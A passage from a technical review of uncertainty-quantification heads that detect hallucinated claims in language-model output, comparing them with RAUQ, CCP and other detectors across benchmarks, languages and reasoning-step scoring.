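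These times exclude claim extraction, and the percentages depend on the setup. When Dentan and colleagues ran CCP on their benchmark MUCH, it added 124 percent to the generation time, but answers in MUCH average only about 25 tokens, and the hardware and implementation also differed. The UQ head's 4.9 percent can fairly be compared with CCP's 8.6, but an engineer using another system would need to measure the overhead again.

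### Missing baselines

The unsupervised scores in the comparison all come from a single run of the model. The team left out semantic entropy and other sampling methods, which would have taken extra work to include. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) points out that most uncertainty scores cannot be applied directly to single claims in a long answer.

*SeSE* (2025) describes how semantic entropy gets around this. A language model splits the text into claims and writes several questions that each claim could answer. The original model then generates new answers to each question, and the method scores these together with the original claim. Mistral's texts contain about 24 claims each, so with three questions per claim and five answers per question, one text would need about 350 further answers.

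The omission still matters, because sampling may be strongest on the kind of error found in the biographies. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) separated errors that arise because the model lacks the knowledge from errors that contradict or go beyond a supplied text. Semantic entropy was the best detector of the first kind, ahead of the attention-based scores they tried, because a model's guesses vary when it doesn't know something. It did poorly on the second kind. On passages that contradicted themselves, its ROC-AUC for the model Qwen 2.5 7B was 0.47, compared with 0.71 for an attention-based score. These researchers scored whole short answers and did not test UQ heads, so a head might well beat semantic entropy on biographies, but nobody can tell from the published comparison.

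Sampling may also be possible with less computation. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compares several families of claim-level scores and finds that the simplest does best or ties for best. This method checks whether the other sampled responses entail each claim, without generating questions. It had the highest PR-AUC in every scenario, even though the other responses may not mention the fact at all. It would be an obvious baseline for a future test of UQ heads.

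The comparison also leaves out checkers that look claims up in an external source. People building an application with a good search index would want to know how many more errors such a checker catches and what it costs to run. Shelmanov and colleagues did not test summarization or translation either, and they list both among the open questions. The missing tasks matter because the main tests vary the subject but always have the model write from memory about something famous. In a summary, a sentence can be true of the world and still be wrong because the source doesn't support it.

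In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), including Shelmanov and Fadeeva, write that trained detectors often fail to generalize to new data or across tasks. The preprint on UQ heads, from the same month, instead reports "substantial generalization" for every trained detector it tests. Both statements could be true if detectors work much better on new subjects than on new tasks, which is plausible but has not been tested for UQ heads.

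### Newer unsupervised scores

Vazhentsev and colleagues propose an alternative, RAUQ, that needs no labels. They noticed that a few attention heads normally put a high weight on the token just before the current one, and that this weight drops when the model writes something false. Asked what King Henry holds in a portrait, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered with a falcon, and at that word the weight in one such attention head fell sharply. In each layer, RAUQ picks the attention head with the highest average weight on the preceding token. It then computes a confidence $c_i$ for each token from the token's probability $p_i$, that weight $a_i$, and the confidence of the token before:

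$$c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the token's probability is 0.8 and the previous confidence was 0.9. With a weight of 0.6, the new confidence is 0.67. If the weight drops to 0.1, the confidence falls to about 0.45, although the probability is unchanged. RAUQ averages the negative logarithms of these confidences over the answer and uses the highest average from any layer as its score.

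The team tested RAUQ with nine models on twelve datasets of question answering, summarization and translation. It did better overall than 15 other scores and added less than 1 percent to the computation. Hajji and colleagues, who work at a different institution, pooled all their datasets and found RAUQ ahead of semantic entropy on five of six models, but they had tuned $\alpha$ partly on the benchmarks used for testing, which gave RAUQ some advantage. RAUQ produces one score for a whole answer, so it competes with UQ heads on short answers but cannot yet identify which claim in a biography is false.

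*Kernel Token Contradiction*, by Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026), is a closer competitor. Like CCP, its score is meant to ignore uncertainty about wording, but it replaces CCP's second model with data on which tokens tend to appear next to each candidate in Wikipedia. Candidates with similar neighbours, such as "699" and "499" in a sentence about a price, count as conflicting, while those with different neighbours, such as "an" and "the", count as a harmless choice of wording. A claim gets a high score only if the model spreads its probability over several conflicting candidates.

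The researchers tested the score on 9,359 claims that 16 models generated in English, French, German and Spanish. CCP had a slightly better overall ROC-AUC. Among the most suspect claims, up to a recall of 20 percent, the new score had an average precision of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for CCP. The new score is therefore better for a reader who wants only a few warnings, most of them correct. It added 5.6 percent to the generation time on an ordinary processor, whereas CCP needed a graphics processor and added 46 percent for comparable results.

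The Wikipedia-based score's 0.78 is not directly comparable with the UQ head's 0.660, because the 0.78 covers only the top of the ranking and the claims, models and base rates all differ. Such differences can change a result considerably, as they did for CCP, whose PR-AUC was 0.639 on MUCH and 0.496 on Mistral's biographies. With the Wikipedia-based score, CCP is no longer the only strong unsupervised baseline, and a UQ head's low computational overhead sets it apart less than it did in 2025.

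## Component tests and results from other teams

The UQ head leads in most of the team's comparisons, but the other detectors usually differ from it in both features and architecture, so the scores don't show which accounts for the advantage. Shelmanov credits the features. He told MBZUAI his intuition was that detectors trained on hidden states memorize topics, and that attention signals "could generalize better". The evidence that hidden states make a detector overfit is much stronger than the evidence that attention transfers better to new subjects.

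### Features and architecture

Shelmanov and colleagues trained several versions of Mistral's head, tuned each one separately, and scored them on biographies held out from training.

| Features | Architecture | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Transformer | 0.582 |
| Factoscope's features | Transformer | 0.588 |
| Hidden states, attention and probabilities | Transformer | 0.589 |
| Lookback Lens's features | Transformer | 0.609 |
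| Attention | Transformer | 0.617 |
| Attention and probabilities | Transformer | 0.642 |
| Attention and probabilities | Simple multilayer network | 0.626 |
| Attention and probabilities | Linear model | 0.556 |

The third row is the best evidence of overfitting. Adding hidden states to attention and probabilities gives the head more information, yet its score falls from 0.642 to 0.589. The training curves also fit this explanation, since heads that use hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while heads that use attention sometimes showed no overfitting after ten. But both the training and test texts are biographies, so these scores don't measure how well either kind of head works on texts about landmarks or books.

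Architecture matters at least as much as features. Replacing the transformer with a linear model lowers the score by 0.086, more than replacing the best features with hidden states does. A simple multilayer network scores only 0.016 below the transformer. The paper gives no error estimates for these scores, but the standard deviation on its biography test set is about 0.02, so that gap could be noise.

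The table also helps explain why Lookback Lens trailed the UQ head by 0.103 on biographies in the main comparison. With the same transformer on top, its features score within 0.008 of the raw attention weights, so most of the gap comes from its linear classifier and its lack of token probabilities. The small difference is slightly surprising, because Lookback Lens measures attention to the prompt and the UQ head mostly measures attention to the last two tokens. The two sets of features seem to carry about the same amount of information about false claims.

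Few of the attention heads contribute much. The team ranked all 1,024 by how strongly their weights correlated with the training labels, then trained UQ heads on the highest-ranked ones. The top 128 gave a PR-AUC of 0.646, compared with 0.641 for all 1,024. The top 32 gave 0.614, and the top eight gave 0.585, which still matches the version that uses hidden states. A single attention head gave 0.375. When the team used one layer at a time, the middle layers did best. Engineers who must recompute attention weights because FlashAttention discards them could therefore compute only an eighth of them without a measurable loss in performance.

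RAUQ, the group's label-free score, relies on the same pattern. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers by Llama 3.1 8B and found that attention differed substantially only for the two preceding tokens, and most for the nearest one. Averaging over all attention heads in a layer largely hid the difference. They suggest that a model attends to the preceding token when the next word follows naturally from it, and that a hallucinating model relies more on general expectations about the topic. This explanation is a conjecture, and it covers only part of what a UQ head can use. In Mistral, some attention heads put more weight on the preceding token during hallucinations instead of less.

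### Does attention transfer better?

RAUQ gives Shelmanov's second claim some support. It has no trained parameters, so it can't memorize topics, and it worked on question answering, summarization and translation, so at least part of the attention signal isn't specific to one subject. But Vazhentsev and colleagues' warning that trained detectors generalize poorly also covers three that use attention, including Lookback Lens and one of the group's own. Using attention evidently doesn't stop a detector from learning the peculiarities of its training set.

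The main benchmark allows a more direct check. The table below shows each detector's average PR-AUC over the seven subjects it was not trained on.

| Detector | Main features | Mistral: biographies | Mistral: other subjects | Llama: biographies | Llama: other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.536 | 0.352 | 0.494 | 0.258 |
| Lookback Lens | Attention | 0.557 | 0.338 | 0.459 | 0.288 |
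| Factoscope | Hidden states, token ranks | 0.611 | 0.369 | 0.499 | 0.295 |
| UQ head | Attention, probabilities | 0.660 | 0.443 | 0.553 | 0.343 |

On Llama, SAPLMA beats Lookback Lens on the training subject but falls behind it on new subjects, as Shelmanov would predict. The opposite happens on Mistral. Factoscope and the UQ head are easier to compare because they share an architecture. If hidden states were the obstacle to transfer, the UQ head's lead over Factoscope should grow on new subjects. It grows from 0.049 to 0.075 on Mistral but shrinks slightly on Llama, from 0.054 to 0.048. The new subjects' lower base rates probably compress these gaps, so the Llama figure deserves little weight, but the table as a whole is weak support for the claim that hidden states hinder transfer.

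Training on more subjects changed little. When the team added every other subject except the one under test, the largest gain was 0.018, on historical events, and scores for inventions and landmarks fell slightly. A head that had mostly memorized facts about people should have gained more from the variety, so this is modest evidence in favour of the attention features. However, the test added only about 600 texts to 3,300 biographies. Training Gemma 2's head on text written by Mistral also lowered its score only modestly, from 0.461 to 0.435, but both sets of texts were biographies, so this is weak evidence about performance on new subjects.

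Another team compared the two kinds of feature in 2026. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measure how widely each attention head spreads its weights $p_j$:

$$s = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

An attention head that puts 0.9 of its weight on one token and 0.1 on another has a spread of 0.18, while a head that splits its weight equally between the two has a spread of 0.50. The researchers expect wrong answers to have higher spreads, because training tends to sharpen the patterns behind facts that a model has learned. They tested this on five models and five datasets, including trivia, medicine and mathematics.

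When they trained and tested simple classifiers on the same dataset, attention spread and hidden states performed almost equally, with ROC-AUCs of 0.867 and 0.868. Their results for new datasets are hard to interpret because the reported figures conflict. In one passage, the hidden-state classifier loses 0.299 when moved to another dataset and the attention classifier loses only 0.131, which would strongly support Shelmanov. But the abstract and an earlier passage put the transferred hidden-state classifier at 0.739, about level with the untrained attention score of 0.736. A loss of 0.299 would have left it at 0.569. If 0.739 is right, hidden states lose no more than attention does.

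In a cross-language study, Alansari and colleagues found that changes in hidden states were the most transferable feature. Together with the evidence above, this leaves the second claim undecided. How a detector processes hidden states may matter more than whether it uses them.

### Retraining the head for whole answers

In *ChainUQ*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), who are outside the group, propose a new detector and compare it with others, including the UQ head. In their task, which differs from the original one, a model reasons step by step to an answer, often with supporting passages in the prompt, and the detector estimates whether the final answer is correct. All the trained detectors have about 2 million parameters, roughly a fifth of the size reported for the original head.

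The researchers trained the detectors on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, then tested them on HotpotQA and three other datasets. The scores below are ROC-AUCs for Llama 3.1 8B, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Dataset | Best unsupervised score | SAPLMA | Factoscope | Lookback Lens | UQ head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.533 | 0.749 | 0.712 | 0.732 | 0.745 |
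| MuSiQue | 0.535 | 0.604 | 0.624 | 0.615 | 0.614 |
| StrategyQA | 0.598 | 0.714 | 0.708 | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| bAbI | 0.513 | 0.641 | 0.644 | 0.640 | 0.625 |

The UQ head's advantage over unsupervised scores held up in most tests. CCP, one of those scores, reached only 0.512 on HotpotQA, barely better than guessing. Yu and colleagues repeated the tests with Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-4, and the UQ head beat the best unsupervised score in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

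The uncertainty head's lead over other trained detectors mostly disappears. It ranked first among the four in the table in four of the 16 combinations, as expected if all four were equally good. Its worst result was a ROC-AUC of 0.449 on StrategyQA with Phi-4, which is worse than guessing, while token entropy reached 0.635. That score is imprecise because Phi-4 answered about 94 percent of the questions correctly, leaving only around 40 wrong answers in the test. Still, the result is a reason to check a trained head before using it on a new task.

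This may not be a straightforward failure to replicate. Yu and colleagues ran the competing methods on a shared store of internal states, and the settings they list for it include attention from the last layer only. The original head uses every layer, and Shelmanov and colleagues found the strongest signals in the middle ones. If the retrained head had only the last layer's attention, it lacked the features that its design depends on. The study shows that a small trained head is useful for judging whole answers, but it is weaker evidence about whether the original combination of features beats the alternatives.

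Yu and colleagues also measured calibration, which the original paper did not report. They fitted isotonic regression, which converts scores into probabilities without changing their order, on held-out answers from each dataset. After this step, the average gap between their own detector's confidence and the observed accuracy on HotpotQA was 0.02. The same step would be an easy way to correct a UQ head's inflated scores if the developer has some labelled answers from the intended use.

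### Persian medical answers

Ghassabi and colleagues stayed closer to the original design. Their heads for the Persian medical models Gaokerena-V and Gaokerena-R score single claims and read attention from every layer. The researchers tested each head on 50 unseen answers.

| Measure | Gaokerena-V | Gaokerena-R |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the test | 1,951 | 1,687 |
| Base rate | 0.210 | 0.175 |
| PR-AUC | 0.482 | 0.465 |
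| PR-AUC divided by base rate | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| Precision | 45% | 30% |
| Recall | 58% | 81% |

Both heads clearly detect hallucinations better than chance in Persian medical text, which is far from English biographies in both language and subject. The researchers retrained the heads on this kind of text, so the results are evidence that the training method works in a new setting, but they don't show that a head trained on English transfers. The researchers give no scores for CCP or any other competing method, so the results also don't show whether a UQ head was the best choice. The claims come from only 50 answers, and claims within an answer are related, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of claims suggests.

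An average answer from Gaokerena-V contains 39 claims, about eight of them false. At a precision of 45 percent, the head flags ten or eleven claims, of which about five are false and six are true, and it misses three or four errors. An unflagged claim still has about a 12 percent chance of being false, compared with 21 percent for a claim picked at random. The flags are useful for deciding what to check first, but treating unflagged text as verified would be dangerous.

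With Gaokerena-R, the head catches nearly five of the six errors in an average answer but also raises about 11 false alarms. The difference is mostly due to which training checkpoint the researchers happened to keep, as they point out, and the nearly identical ROC-AUCs support this. A hospital could adjust either head's threshold to suit the time its staff have for checking. Ghassabi and colleagues say that current performance is insufficient for direct clinical use.

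Their training runs also qualify the overfitting result. Both heads read attention instead of hidden states, yet their validation scores peaked after three and four passes through the data. The timing is uncertain because the validation sets contained only 92 answers and the scores fluctuated, but it suggests that heads that read attention can also stop improving quickly when the training set is smaller.

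### Checking reasoning steps

In December 2025, Shelmanov made the broader claim to MBZUAI that heads with 10 to 20 million parameters can replace "massive reward models" with comparable performance and much less computation. He meant process reward models, which are separate language models that score each step of another model's reasoning. A developer can use the scores to choose among several attempts at a problem.

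Ni and colleagues, including Shelmanov and Fadeeva, adapted the UQ head to this job by treating a reasoning step like a claim. If $U(r_t)$ is the head's uncertainty about step $t$, the score of a whole solution depends on its weakest step:

$$Q(r) = \min_t\,(1 - U(r_t))$$

If one solution has step uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, and another has 0.3 at every step, the first scores 0.4 and the second 0.7. The developer would keep the second, although its average uncertainty is slightly higher. The head can also be used while a solution is being written, with the model drafting several versions of the next step and continuing from the one with the lowest uncertainty.

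The team trained heads with 9.8 million parameters for Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. Each model solved 10,800 mathematics problems three times, and DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model that was given the correct final answers, labelled every step. In a second version, each model labelled its own steps, so no larger model was needed. The researchers compared the heads with reward models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, planning and general questions.

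On average, the results support Shelmanov's statement. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*, the published version of the work, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026) report that the heads match or exceed reward models up to 810 times larger. According to MBZUAI's *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026), the best reward models kept a slight advantage on mathematics, while the heads did better on average on planning and general questions, which neither had been trained for. The heads also ran 2.6 to 25 times faster when guiding a search through possible solutions. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone, so a developer might want both, at least for mathematics.

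The step-level test favours the heads in one respect, because DeepSeek-R1 supplied both the test labels and one set of training labels. A head trained on those labels could score higher by reproducing DeepSeek-R1's mistakes, whereas the reward models learned from other labels. The effect is probably limited, since DeepSeek-R1 agreed with human annotators on 95 percent of 17,067 mathematical steps and on 87 to 99 percent of steps in smaller samples from other tasks. The team also tested how often each method selected a solution with the right final answer. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they checked those answers by exact match, without a judge.

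"Replace" is still too strong in one respect. A reward model takes text as input, so one reward model can check solutions from many language models, including those whose internals are inaccessible. A UQ head works with only one open model, so it suits a developer who runs that model heavily and can spread the training cost over many uses.

Shelmanov explains the transfer from mathematics to other tasks by saying that confidence is "more or less universal across domains". He also calls the method "a kind of lie detector", which is misleading because, by his own description, it detects hesitation, and a model can deceive without hesitating. The successor also works from hidden states alone, so the group no longer treats attention as essential, whatever role it played in the original head.

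*Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a related approach by other researchers. A confidence predictor uses the activations of attention heads to score each reasoning step, then steers the model toward steps it rates as reliable. This approach outperformed existing methods on a range of tasks and also worked on smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The predictor is not a UQ head, but the results support the idea that a model's internals contain usable information about its reasoning errors.

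The largest model in these experiments with UQ heads is Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the method works on much larger models. Results from Ostmeier and colleagues are somewhat encouraging. Their untrained attention score was the best training-free method on all three Qwen3 models they tested, including one with 32 billion parameters. But token entropy did better on Llama 3.1 8B, so the usefulness of the attention signal doesn't depend only on model size.
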